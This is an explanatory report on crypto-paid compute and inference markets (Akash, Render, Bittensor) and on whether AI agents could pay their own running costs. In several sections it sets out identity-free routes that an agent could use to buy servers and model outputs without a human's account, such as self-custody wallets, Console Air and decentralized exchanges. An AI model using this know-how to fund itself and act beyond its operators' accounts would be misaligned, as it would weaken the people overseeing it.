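# Token-paid compute and inference markets, and whether AI agents could use them to pay their own running costs

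## What these markets sell and what a self-funding agent would need from them

A token-paid compute market is an online network where independent owners rent out their computers and take payment in crypto tokens. Akash is a well-known example. A crypto token is a transferable unit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Inference markets sell the outputs of AI models, usually at a price per million text tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Bittensor hosts several of these markets. The sector is small. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Wu (2026) estimates that the tokens of AI and compute networks make up roughly 1–2% of the crypto market's total value.

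In principle, any person or computer program that holds a cryptographic key can buy on these networks. An AI agent might therefore be self-funding, meaning that it earns money, keeps it and pays its own running costs without relying on a human's account.

### An agent and its bills

An agent is a language model plus a fairly ordinary program, which engineers call a harness. *Sapien* (2026) describes how the two work together. The harness sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with the next action, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model indicates that the task is complete. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives a very similar definition, broad enough to cover a script of a few dozen lines.

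The harness and the model usually run on different machines. Large models need expensive hardware, so agents typically reach them over a network, on servers that belong to either a commercial provider or the agent's operator (*Agent Lightning*, 2025). The harness can often run on a small rented server. Keeping an agent running therefore requires paying for both a small machine that stays on and a supply of model outputs, which can come from different sellers.

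*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's running costs into inference (the model's work), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. Inference costs can grow quickly because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps at every new step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about five million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Actual bills are lower because many providers discount recently processed text and a harness can shorten the record.

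Hosting and storage cost money even when the agent has no work. Tools add charges for things like data or domain names, and each blockchain transfer carries a fee. Retries add a cost that is easy to overlook. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent cannot recover the money spent on a failed call to a paid tool, and criticizes existing agents for not planning against a hard budget.

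Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding once its expected revenue at least covers these costs over some chosen period. But they note that even a solvent agent runs on a particular host, and anyone who shuts down that host stops the agent, however much money it holds.

### Accounts, wallets and digital dollars

Ordinary cloud companies sell to named customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for contact details, a valid payment method, a billing address and a phone number where it can send a code. It also asks for a credit card, which it says is to prevent fraud.

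Some model developers go further and check customers' identities. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require identity or business checks before giving a customer access to certain products or models. The identity check requires an original, physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and one individual can verify only one account or organization. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks "for a few use cases". Neither company demands documents from everyone, so these rules don't block all access. But an agent that gets access with its owner's card and passport is running on a human's account, which a self-funding agent is supposed to do without.

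Software can already handle much of the paperwork. In April 2026, the web-hosting and network company Cloudflare announced that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, register domains and put programs online (Cloudflare, 2026). The customer is still a human user, and the agent acts on that user's behalf. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity, the user must accept Cloudflare's terms, and Stripe by default limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider.

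A crypto wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key yields an address to which anyone can send tokens, and whoever holds the private key can spend them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors come from universities and several blockchain companies, lists among crypto's characteristic features the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification. An agent can create a wallet instantly and receive its first payment without anyone's permission.

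That freedom carries risks. A thief who copies the private key can take the money, and, as Wu notes, nobody can undo a blockchain payment. An agent on a rented machine also has to keep its key where the machine's owner can reach it. Some providers offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to stop the owner from reading or changing what runs inside it, but Allen and colleagues caution that this hardware may also be vulnerable to attack.

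An agent also has to choose which token to hold. Most of its suppliers set their prices in dollars, so an agent whose savings fall by a third in a week may be unable to pay its running costs. A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer tries to hold at the value of one dollar. Wu reports that stablecoins, USDC in particular, dominate payments by agents because they make prices predictable. An agent that holds only stablecoins may not need a blockchain's own token for transaction fees. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agent finance, describes wallets that pay the fees in other tokens.

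Stablecoins, however, depend on the company that issues them. Allen and colleagues point out that Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues the rival USDT, can freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. Although nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain's own rules, as Qu and colleagues observe, an issuer can still freeze the stablecoins in it.

A seller can also accept crypto without being decentralized in any other way. Qu and colleagues report that OpenRouter and AI/ML API, two services that give access to many language models, already do. For an agent with money but no identity documents, a conventional company that accepts stablecoins and asks for little identification may work just as well as a network with its own token.

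### Machines, finished jobs and model outputs

Buyers on Akash rent bare machines with processors, memory and graphics cards, and install whatever software they like. io.net sells much the same thing. This is the most basic purchase for an agent, since it can run its harness on the machine and, with enough graphics cards, could run the model there too.

Render mainly sells finished rendering jobs. A 3D artist uploads a scene, and the owners of graphics cards compute the images and send them back. The buyer's payment destroys RENDER tokens, and the network pays the owners in newly created ones, a design called burn-and-mint. An agent might buy such a job for a client, but it can't use one to run itself, because the buyer never controls the machine.

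Inference services sell model outputs. The buyer sends text and receives text, and the seller runs the hardware. Some of these services are ordinary companies. Others run on Bittensor's subnets, separate markets that each have their own task. In each subnet, participants called miners do the AI work, and validators score it to decide who receives newly created tokens. An agent that buys outputs this way still needs a machine to run its harness.

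In theory an agent could rent graphics cards and run a model itself instead of using an inference service, but a large model needs more hardware than a single agent would use. Allen and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that can be served on 16 of Nvidia's H100 graphics cards. A single agent would pay for all 16 cards and leave most of their capacity idle, whereas an inference service spreads the cost over many buyers. Allen and colleagues think inference suits compute markets best when the user can wait for an answer, as in document review, because machines in different places have to communicate over the public internet.

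A market of independent hardware owners can normally offer only open-weight models, because whoever runs a model needs a copy of it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameters of their leading models. If thousands of anonymous machine owners had copies, they could duplicate them for nothing, and the developer could no longer charge for access or withdraw the model.

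The ways around the limit are not very satisfying. A provider can hold an account with the developer of a closed model and resell its answers, but the developer can cut off the supply, and the agent still depends indirectly on a company that may want to identify its customers. Sentient GRID, one of the designs in the survey by Allen and colleagues, lets anyone download a model but degrades its outputs unless the owner has authorized the use. This protects the developer's income but also leaves the developer in control.

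### Where the networks came from

Volunteers on projects such as Folding@home gave spare computer time to science long before anyone was paid in tokens for it. Golem raised money in 2016 to build a paid market for idle machines, with 3D rendering as an early use. iExec, founded by French computer scientists, held a token sale in 2017, and Render, created by the graphics-software company OTOY, sold its first tokens the same year. Akash started its blockchain in 2020 and Bittensor started in 2021, both before ChatGPT made language models a mass product. The industry now groups compute markets with token-paid wireless, mapping and energy networks under the label DePIN, for "decentralized physical infrastructure networks".

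### Five questions about "decentralized"

The word "decentralized" in that label can mislead. In *SoK: A Stratified Approach to Blockchain Decentralization*, Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022) argue that a blockchain can be decentralized in some respects and centralized in others. They divide a blockchain system into eight layers, from hardware to geography, and examine which resource matters at each layer, who controls it and what could go wrong if control became concentrated. A system fails their "Minimum Decentralization Test" if a single person or organization controls enough of any one layer to break an important property, such as the ledger's ability to keep processing transactions.

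Their method covers ledgers, but a compute market also includes machines that do the customers' work, a website where customers buy, and often digital dollars issued by a third party. For an agent trying to keep itself running, the method comes down to five questions.

1. **Who keeps the ledger?** Whoever controls enough of the computers that maintain it can delay or exclude a payment.
2. **Who can change the rules?** A vote of token holders or a decision by the founding team could alter fees, rewards or the terms on which a buyer gets access.
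3. **Who owns the machines?** A long list of providers means little if a few firms own most of the hardware, or if several providers rent from the same data centre.
4. **Who runs the shop front?** Many buyers use a website or an API (a connection through which programs place orders), and its operator can ask for a name or go offline. When AWS failed in October 2025, Wu reports, the crypto exchange Coinbase went down within minutes while the Bitcoin and Ethereum ledgers kept running.
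5. **Who issues the money?** An agent with a full wallet of USDC still depends on Circle.

Researchers have answered some of these questions much more thoroughly than others. *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (2025) finds that researchers mostly measure who produces the ledger's entries and who owns the tokens, and give little attention to governance. Allen and colleagues surveyed token-based markets for data and AI models, including Bittensor. They found decentralized payment in nearly all of them, but could not tell how else decentralization affected the products.

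Even if the answer to all five questions is "no single party", that isn't necessarily good for a buyer. Ovezik and colleagues stress that decentralization is a means to an end, and that a centralized system can be safer and more reliable. An agent may prefer a dependable company to many strangers with unreliable machines, as long as the company will serve it.

### What the evidence can show

Design documents and source code explain how a network should work, including who may join, how payment moves and who can vote, but they can't show that anyone uses it. Marketing figures need particular care. Akash has reported average savings of 70–85% against AWS. Allen and colleagues cite this claim, then warn that hourly graphics-card prices can mislead. A buyer of inference needs to know how many text tokens a dollar buys.

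Ledger data are harder to fake, since anyone can inspect a public blockchain and add up its payments, holdings and votes. But a ledger lists addresses, and one person can control hundreds of them, so a payment between two addresses may be a sale or an owner moving their own money. The ledger also doesn't reliably show whether a human or a program signed the payment, so it is a poor way to count self-funding agents.

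Usage records come largely from the networks' own dashboards. According to Wu, io.net listed 327,000 registered devices, of which about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day, depending on the measure. The registered total included old registrations and fake devices from a 2024 attack, and Wu knows of no independent body that monitors such gaps. High machine activity doesn't prove customer demand either, because many networks pay providers in newly created tokens (emission), which providers can receive whether or not a customer has paid.

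In a technical test, outsiders rent a machine or send requests to a model, then check whether they received what the seller promised. This can expose faults that payment records would not show, but it covers only the providers tested, on the days they were tested. Allen and colleagues call for more systematic third-party measurement of compute networks.

Field reports from people who gave an agent a wallet and let it act on its own can prove that something is possible. For example, one well-documented purchase without a human account would show that an agent can buy a server, but it would be little evidence of how often such attempts fail. The people reporting have usually built the agent themselves, people publish successes more readily than failures, and reports can easily leave out a human's starting deposit or repairs.

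Earning tests give agents paid work and compare their income with their expenses. Their results become outdated quickly as models improve and prices change. Many tests also record only one side, and Qu and colleagues complain that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together. An agent can therefore be scored as successful on a paid task that it lost money on.

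## How Akash and Render rent out machines

Akash rents out machines by auction, while Render's own software assigns rendering jobs to them. Both networks use burn-and-mint, though under quite different rules.

### Buying a machine on Akash

To rent machines on Akash, a buyer first writes a text file listing the programs to run and the processors, memory, storage and graphics cards they require. Each program comes in a container, which bundles it with the files it needs to run. The buyer also sets a maximum price and can limit the order to certain locations or to providers that an auditor has vouched for. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the steps that follow.

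1. The buyer submits the request to Akash's blockchain with a deposit of at least $5 or so. This opens an order, which lasts about five minutes.
2. Providers bid for the order in a reverse auction, where sellers compete by offering lower prices. No bid can exceed the buyer's maximum. Bids usually arrive within two minutes.
3. The buyer accepts a bid, which need not be the cheapest, and the blockchain records a lease at that price.
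4. The buyer sends detailed instructions directly to the provider, whose machine downloads the containers and typically starts them within a minute.
5. The provider earns a fixed amount for every new block on the chain, about once every six seconds, until someone closes the lease or the deposit runs out.

The deposit sits in escrow, an account that the blockchain's rules control. An older guide, Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, explains that sending tokens from buyer to provider at every block would be too slow and risky. Providers also put down a deposit with each bid, because free bids would cause similar problems. They get it back when the bid closes.

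Take a small graphics-card rental. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists an average of $0.36 an hour for an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, and $2.73 for an H100. At 600 blocks an hour, the gaming card costs $0.0006 per block. The minimum deposit would keep it running for almost 14 hours, but would pay for an H100 for only 1 hour and 50 minutes. A 30-day month on the gaming card would cost about $259. (Anyone checking these sums against Akash's guide should know that its own example drops a zero. It shows $4.25 lasting more than eight hours at a price that would really use up the money in 50 minutes.)

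When the deposit reaches zero, the lease closes and the containers stop immediately. Akash sends no automatic warning, so an agent running on a rented machine has to watch its balance and add money in time. It should also keep a copy of its records elsewhere. A provider can end a lease too, though Akash says this is rare, and the buyer then gets the unspent money back. To get more memory, an agent has to close its lease and hold a new auction, and it may end up with a different provider.

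A program can handle the whole purchase. Akash Network's *Deploy with akt* documents a command-line tool that can submit the order, wait for bids, accept the cheapest and start the containers with one command, without asking for confirmation. It reports each step in a format that other programs can read. If something fails after the buyer has committed money, the tool prints the commands for retrying or closing the deployment but doesn't close it automatically, so an agent that ignored the message could keep paying for a machine it wasn't using.

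An order on Akash might also attract no bids, and a buyer wouldn't learn this from the documentation. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent one H200, a data-centre card from Nvidia, for *Akash Network*, a review from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They could get neither an H200 nor an H100. They then requested several other cards, including the RTX 4090, and spent hours looking at a screen that read "Waiting for bids". This was a single trial, and Akash's supply may have changed since.

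### How burn-and-mint works on Akash

Akash originally took payment only in AKT. This was awkward for both sides because a lease's dollar price could change sharply while it was running. Akash later let buyers pay in stablecoins such as USDC. According to Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the design document for the current system, this increased revenue but gave buyers less reason to acquire AKT.

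The current system went live on 23 March 2026 and is meant to keep dollar prices while restoring demand for AKT. A buyer exchanges AKT for ACT, a credit worth one dollar of computing that the buyer can't sell or transfer. The lease uses up ACT, and the provider receives AKT worth the same number of dollars at the price on the day of conversion. Customers who pay by card never have to handle AKT, because Akash's website buys it on the open market and converts it.

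Akash's documents differ on who makes that last conversion. In the design document, the network does it automatically and pays the provider in AKT. In Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview*, written for people trying out the system before its launch, the provider receives ACT and converts it in a separate step. Providers also receive ACT in the current deployment guide. If providers convert ACT themselves, they can choose when, and the timing determines how much AKT the network has to pay out.

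The new system makes buying a little harder for an agent that keeps its savings in USDC. The agent could previously pay with USDC directly. Now it has to exchange USDC for AKT, set some AKT aside for transaction fees, convert the rest to ACT and wait about a minute for the credits to arrive. Once it holds ACT, however, a fall in AKT's price no longer reduces the computing it can buy. It can also convert unused ACT back into AKT at the current price.

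### Does every workload reduce the supply of AKT?

Javed (2026) claims in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*, a post on Akash's blog, that this system turns every workload into "a deflationary event", meaning that each purchase leaves less AKT in circulation. Javed repeats the claim in *Q1 2026 Report*, but the arithmetic doesn't support it.

Suppose that a buyer wants $100 of computing when AKT costs $0.80. The network takes 125 AKT and issues 100 ACT. The provider later earns all 100 ACT and converts them. The result depends on the price of AKT at that point:

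| AKT price at conversion | AKT paid to the provider | Circulating supply compared with before the purchase |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1.00 | 100 | 25 AKT lower |
| $0.80 | 125 | unchanged |
| $0.50 | 200 | 75 AKT higher |

The change in AKT supply is the dollar amount multiplied by (1 / price at conversion − 1 / price at purchase). Supply falls if AKT becomes more expensive between purchase and conversion, and rises if it becomes cheaper. If the price stays constant, supply doesn't change, except for the effect of a 0.25% spread that the design allows the network to charge when it issues ACT.

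The design document includes an example in which a $1,000 purchase increases the supply by about 234 AKT because the price drops from $1.14 to $0.90. In his post, Javed works through only the opposite case, a rise to $1.50, and concludes that 210 AKT are "permanently removed from supply".

Even that is doubtful, because the "burned" AKT still exists. The network moves it into a vault, a locked account on the blockchain, and uses it to pay providers before creating more. In the $0.50 case above, if the vault held no other funds, the network would pay out the original 125 AKT and create only the remaining 75. In the $1.00 case, 25 AKT would stay in the vault, but the design lets the network use them to pay other providers if the price falls later, so they could return to circulation.

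*Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that AKT fell 12.1% in a week, to $0.61 on 3 November 2026. A buyer who bought $100 of ACT at the start of that week would have given up about 144 AKT. A provider who converted the same credits at the end would have received about 164, adding roughly 20 AKT to the supply.

The system keeps AKT off the market between purchase and conversion. The design document assumes that an average buyer keeps a week's worth of credit, which would lock up AKT worth about a week of spending at any one time. Purchases also create demand for AKT, but providers have to pay for electricity in ordinary money. If they sell the AKT they receive, they offset much of that demand.

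A falling AKT price is also the main danger to the system, because the vault holds AKT to back ACT, which buys a fixed dollar amount of computing. Akash tracks the value of the AKT in the vault divided by the value of all outstanding ACT. The network is meant to issue a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95, and it stops creating ACT below 0.90. If all the ACT had been bought at one AKT price and the vault had no reserve, a fall of just over 10% in that price would stop the creation of ACT. Akash planned a starting reserve for this reason.

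During such a halt, buyers can still spend the ACT they have and top up existing leases with AKT. An agent that had only USDC would first need to buy AKT somewhere else. Before launch, Akash ran a two-week trial of the whole system, which included 24 hours of testing for the halt and another 24 for the warning. It paid people to look for faults, and Javed reports that they found one. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the network stopped issuing credits when it should only have given a warning. Akash fixed this. Akash ran these tests itself, on a trial network where the tokens had no market value, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave in a real price crash.

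### Render's jobs

A Render job starts in 3D software such as OctaneRender or Blender. The artist uploads the scene with its models and textures and selects the frames to compute. Render distributes the frames among the owners of suitable graphics cards, whom it calls node operators.

A fast card finishes more frames in an hour than a slow one, so an hourly price would make little sense. For OctaneRender jobs, Render measures work in OctaneBench-hours, which are a card's score on a speed test multiplied by the hours it works. A card that scores 500 takes two hours to do 1,000 OctaneBench-hours of work, while a card that scores 1,000 takes one hour. Priority service costs more per OctaneBench-hour than economy service.

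Render's software assigns jobs to operators instead of having them bid, based on the service level, the memory the scene needs and how reliably each operator has completed earlier jobs. In the network's original design, the artist first receives watermarked images and approves them to release the payment and get clean copies, while an operator who delivers bad images loses reputation and receives less work. This check relies on the artist seeing when an image is wrong. Someone buying text from a language model usually can't tell as easily whether the seller ran the right model.

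Render's burn-and-mint system, which its token holders approved in 2023, also prices each job in dollars, and the network destroys RENDER worth that amount. Akash pays out enough AKT to match what each provider has earned in dollars, whereas Render creates new tokens on a schedule it sets in advance. Operators receive a share of these tokens for the jobs they complete and can also earn some for keeping their machines available.

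Suppose, with invented numbers, that the schedule creates 100,000 RENDER in a period and customers' payments destroy 40,000, so the supply grows by 60,000. If customers buy twice as much at the same token price, the schedule still creates 100,000, and the supply grows by only 20,000. An extra job on Render leaves the supply lower than it would have been without that job, which is closer to what Akash claims for its own system. But the supply still grows as long as the schedule creates more than payments destroy.

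OTOY created Render and also makes OctaneRender, the software the network was built around. The Render Network Foundation, a non-profit, now runs the process by which token holders vote on changes, but OTOY remains an important developer and supplier.

Render has moved into AI mainly by opening its graphics cards to other kinds of software. In 2023 token holders approved a plan for io.net to use some of the network's spare machines for AI work. In 2025 Render began building a separate network for AI and other general computing, with its own operators. The watermark check and the OctaneBench price were designed for images and don't carry over to this work. An agent would need the newer network to run on Render.

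### A key or an account

Customers of Render's rendering service must sign in with an OTOY account. They can pay by card or with tokens, but they can't use the service with only a wallet. An agent could perhaps register with an email address, but it would then depend on OTOY continuing to accept the account.

Akash lets customers pay by card or sign transactions with their own wallets, and it has recently separated the two options. Its original website, Console, used to offer both. Akash Network's *Console Split*, a proposal from April 2026, argued that this confused customers and forced developers to build nearly every feature twice. Self-custody, in which the buyer alone holds the private key, moved to a separate program called Console Air. Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air* said Akash would remove self-custody from the main site on 18 May 2026.

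Customers can now log in to Console with an email address or a Google or GitHub account and pay by card, while Akash manages a wallet for them in the background. Console Air has no email registration and doesn't take cards. Buyers connect a wallet that contains AKT, convert some of it to ACT and sign each transaction themselves, according to Akash Network's *console air onboarding*. Both sites connect buyers to the same providers and auction.

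The command-line tool, which suits an agent better than a website does, offers the same choice. It can sign transactions with a key stored on the agent's machine, or it can use a Console account, in which case Akash pays the deposit from the customer's credit. Only the first option, self-custody, lets the agent buy without anyone's account. Console Air is open source and people can run their own copies, so Akash couldn't close the self-custody route just by taking down a website.

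The agent still has to acquire AKT, which Akash suggests buying on Coinbase, Kraken, Crypto.com or Osmosis. The first three are companies that check their customers' identities. Osmosis is a decentralized exchange that requires only a wallet, so an agent could trade tokens there without identity documents if it can first move its money to a blockchain that Osmosis supports.

So, by design, a buyer on Akash needs only a key and some tokens. The design documents don't show whether many buyers use the network that way. The only figure Akash gives in its proposal is that credit cards accounted for more than 85% of spending through Console, which suggests that most of Console's revenue came from people who preferred an ordinary account. That figure leaves out people who bought through the command line, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining customers were programs.

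### What Akash is changing

Akash spent much of 2026 trying to widen its supply of machines. In February it opened early access to Homenode, which lets people rent out a gaming computer from home. Providers had previously needed several servers and some expertise. According to Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* (2026), the owner of an RTX 4090 or 5090 installs a dedicated operating system from a USB stick and can keep their normal system on the same computer. It's unclear how finished the product is, because the press release calls it an open beta while Javed's quarterly report describes testing "before the alpha release", normally an earlier stage.

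Javed also argues that Homenode protects customers from attacks on data centres, because machines in other countries would immediately take over. That could work for a service that sends each request to whichever machine is available, such as AkashML, Akash's inference service. But an ordinary lease belongs to one provider, and if that provider's house loses power, the buyer needs a second lease already running elsewhere or has to hold a new auction. Akash's deployment guide tells customers who need high reliability to rent from several providers and arrange the switching themselves. For an agent with a small budget, that could mean paying for a second machine as a backup.

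Akash has announced a second product, Compute Forwards, but its website still listed it as "coming soon" on 1 December 2026. A forward is a contract that fixes the price today for something delivered later, in this case an hour on a graphics card. An agent with steady work might use one to protect itself against a rise in its hosting bill, but it would have to commit money to hours it might not need.

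The largest change is the planned move from Akash's own blockchain to Solana, a much bigger chain that many applications share. The Block reported in October 2025 that Akash intended to leave its chain but had no timetable. Two months later, Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security* explained that running a separate chain required holders to lock up large amounts of AKT as stake and took developers' time away from the marketplace. Akash wanted to pay for security according to use. It now has to pay around 100 operators to maintain its ledger. Daodu reports Akash's estimate that the entire marketplace would pay 0.075 SOL a day in Solana fees, or about $7 at the price he gives.

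Token holders approved the move to Solana on 2 November 2026, with 97.3% in favour, but the vote covered less than Akash's announcement implied. In *Akash Announces Migration to Solana to Power the Next Generation* (2026), the company said that it would move its blockchain infrastructure within 24 months and that the marketplace, AkashML and Homenode would run on Solana. Daodu points out that the vote covered only the token. Holders will be able to exchange each AKT for one new AKT on Solana through a one-way service that stays open for two years.

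Moving the marketplace requires another vote, which Akash has not scheduled. Before the move, Akash plans a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more providers, then a 14-day rehearsal. Render's token has already moved to Solana, and Daodu notes that it has since lost 89% of its value while Solana's own token rose 120%. The move may not have caused that loss, but a similar fall in AKT would make Akash's burn-and-mint system create tokens instead of removing them.

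The move could make paying easier for agents, since USDC and many exchanges already operate on Solana. In the meantime, the marketplace may be on one chain while a growing share of the tokens is on another. The one-way service can't return AKT to the old chain to pay for a lease, so an agent still renting there should keep enough of the old token to cover its bills.

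## How Bittensor pays for model outputs

Bittensor normally pays its miners about every 72 minutes, whether or not anyone has bought their work, while Akash providers earn nothing until somebody rents their machines. Bittensor's customers pay separately, through channels that its blockchain doesn't control.

### Miners, validators and owners

Bittensor's subnets share one blockchain. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counts 128 subnets in March 2026, with tasks ranging from text generation to protein folding. A subnet's creator owns it and decides what its miners must do and how its validators should test them. The tests run on ordinary computers outside the blockchain. The blockchain receives only the scores, so the same payment system can serve subnets with very different tasks and tests.

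Maymin puts the limit at 256 participants per subnet, including both miners and validators. CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* reports a later update meant to raise it to 2,500. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, validators must have stake worth at least 1,000 tokens and, by default, rank among the subnet's 128 largest stakeholders. Token holders who don't want to test AI models can place their stake with a validator and receive part of its earnings.

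Since February 2025, each subnet has paid participants in its own crypto token, which Bittensor calls alpha, rather than in TAO. A young subnet pays out up to one new token every 12-second block. By default, 41% goes to the miners, 41% to the validators and the people who staked with them, and 18% to the subnet's owner. The owner can now change this split as long as miners get at least 33% and validators no more than 50%, though Bittensor still described the percentages as fixed in July 2026.

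### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into pay

At the end of each round, which normally lasts 360 blocks, the blockchain converts the validators' scores into payments. The rule it uses, Yuma Consensus, has five steps.

1. Each validator gives the miners weights, and the chain scales them so that they add up to 1. A validator's influence depends on its stake in the subnet's token plus 18% of its stake in TAO.
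2. For each miner, the chain finds the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support. A validator supports a weight if it gave the miner that much or more. The result is a stake-weighted median.
3. The chain cuts every weight above the median down to it, which Bittensor calls clipping. Lower weights stay as they are.
4. It multiplies each clipped weight by the validator's stake and adds up the results for each miner. A miner's share of the reward is its own total divided by the total for all miners.
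5. Validators earn more if they supported miners who received large shares. By default, the part of a weight that the chain clipped earns them nothing.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the stake and score two miners. A and B rate the miners about equally. C gives all its weight to miner 1, perhaps because C owns that miner.

| Validator | Stake | Weight on miner 1 | After clipping | Weight on miner 2 | After clipping |
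|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Only C supports a weight of 1.0 for miner 1, and C has just 20% of the stake. A and C both support 0.6 and have 65% between them, so 0.6 is the median. For miner 2, B alone supports 0.5, but A and B together support 0.4. The totals are:

- Miner 1: 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.565
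- Miner 2: 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.32

Miner 1 gets 0.565 / 0.885, or about 64% of the miners' reward, and miner 2 gets about 36%.

Without clipping, miner 1 would have received 64.5%, less than one percentage point more. The chain cut C's inflated score for miner 1, but it also cut B's honest score for miner 2. It left C's zero for miner 2 unchanged because clipping only lowers weights. If C had scored the miners as A did, miner 1 would have received 58.5%, so C's zero still raised miner 1's share by about five percentage points.

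The rule works much better against a validator who supports a miner that no other validator supports. If C had put all its weight on a third miner and A and B had given that miner none, the median would have been zero and the miner would have earned nothing, instead of the 20% it would have received without clipping.

### How validators earn their part

The chain keeps a record, called a bond, of how much each validator has contributed to each miner's clipped score. In the example, A contributed 0.27 of miner 1's 0.565, or about 48%, and 0.18 of miner 2's 0.32, or about 56%. To calculate a validator's pay, the chain multiplies its bond in each miner by that miner's share of the reward, then adds up the results.

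If the three validators kept giving the same scores, they would eventually divide the validators' reward like this:

| Validator | Share of stake | Share of validators' reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 45% | 50.8% |
| B | 35% | 35.6% |
| C | 20% | 13.6% |

C's favouritism costs it about a third of what its stake would otherwise have earned. The favouritism might still be worthwhile if C owns miner 1, since the miners' reward is as large as the validators'.

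In each round, bonds move a tenth of the way towards the latest figures, so they take about eight hours to cover half the distance. This delay favours a validator that recognizes a good miner before the others do, because its bond is already large when they raise their scores for that miner. Subnet owners can switch to a newer version of the bond calculation, Yuma3, which calculates validators' pay somewhat differently.

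### When one holder has more than half

Now give C 55% of the stake, leave A with 25% and B with 20%, and keep all their scores the same.

C alone can now support a weight of 1.0 for miner 1, so the chain doesn't clip any of that miner's scores. For miner 2, A and B together have only 45%, which isn't enough to support any weight above zero. The median is therefore zero, so the chain cuts both of their scores for miner 2 to zero, and miner 1 gets the entire reward.

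The penalties also fall on the wrong validators. C would receive 68.75% of the validators' reward with 55% of the stake, A 18.75% with 25%, and B 12.5% with 20%. Someone with a majority of the stake can therefore set up their own miner, give it a perfect score and collect most of what the subnet pays to miners and validators, while anyone who scores honestly loses money by disagreeing. In its own account of the rule, Bittensor promises resistance to attack only "when majority stake is honest". *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) found that a small number of wallets held such a majority in many subnets in early 2025.

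An honest majority doesn't guarantee good work either, because Yuma Consensus measures whether validators agree, and they may all be using the same poor test. They can also copy one another's scores, which saves them the cost of running the models.

Lui and Sun conclude that stake matters more to miners' earnings than performance does. In nearly two years of records up to February 2025, the correlation between earnings and trust, their measure of performance, was only about 0.10–0.30, compared with 0.50–0.80 between earnings and the miners' own stake.

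I would be cautious about this result if it were the only evidence against the scoring rule, because a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula.

Bittensor credited rewards to miners as stake, so a successful miner would have built up a large stake even if stake had no effect on its earnings. Trust is also a poor measure of quality because it reflects how much validators agreed about a miner. Bittensor has since stopped calculating trust.

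### How subnets compete for new TAO

Yuma Consensus divides rewards within a subnet. A separate rule divides newly created TAO among the subnets, and Bittensor has changed it repeatedly.

| Period | What determined a subnet's share |
|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Votes by the 64 largest validators |
| February–November 2025 | The price of the subnet's token |
| November 2025–June 2026 | Net inflows of TAO |
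| June–July 2026 | Average token price, with a penalty for withholding miners' rewards |
| Since 27 July 2026 | The same, with an added "gate" that favours the leading subnets |

The February 2025 change replaced the vote with a market. Each subnet got a pool containing TAO and its own token, and anyone could trade one for the other. In the simplest version, the price is the amount of TAO divided by the number of subnet tokens, and a trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. If a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, each token costs 0.1 TAO. A buyer who puts in 100 TAO receives about 909 tokens, and the price rises to 0.121 TAO. Under the first market rule, that purchase would also have increased the subnet's share of new TAO.

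From November 2025, the network allocated emissions according to how much TAO had recently entered each subnet's pool, minus how much had left. This was easy to exploit. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes how someone who owned several subnets could buy tokens in one, collect the extra emissions, then sell and move the money to the next. The inflow figure was a moving average, so the effect of the sale faded and the owner could eventually return to the first subnet and start again. Learn Bittensor's *Emission* dates the return to price-based emissions to June 2026.

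The current calculation first gives each subnet a weight equal to its average token price divided by the sum of all subnets' average prices. New subnets' averages adjust very slowly, which makes it harder to gain emissions through a sudden burst of buying. The network then reduces the weight of any subnet that withholds rewards from its miners, so withholding half the rewards halves the weight. A subnet withholds rewards when its validators direct part of the miners' reward to the subnet owner's keys, and the chain doesn't pay out that part.

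The gate comes last. It compares each subnet's adjusted share, s, with a midpoint, m, and keeps this fraction of it:

1 / (1 + (m / s)³)

With a midpoint of 1%, a subnet with a 2% share keeps 89% of it, while a subnet with a 0.5% share keeps only 11%, so the ratio between their shares rises from 4 to 32. The network then scales all the shares to add up to 100%.

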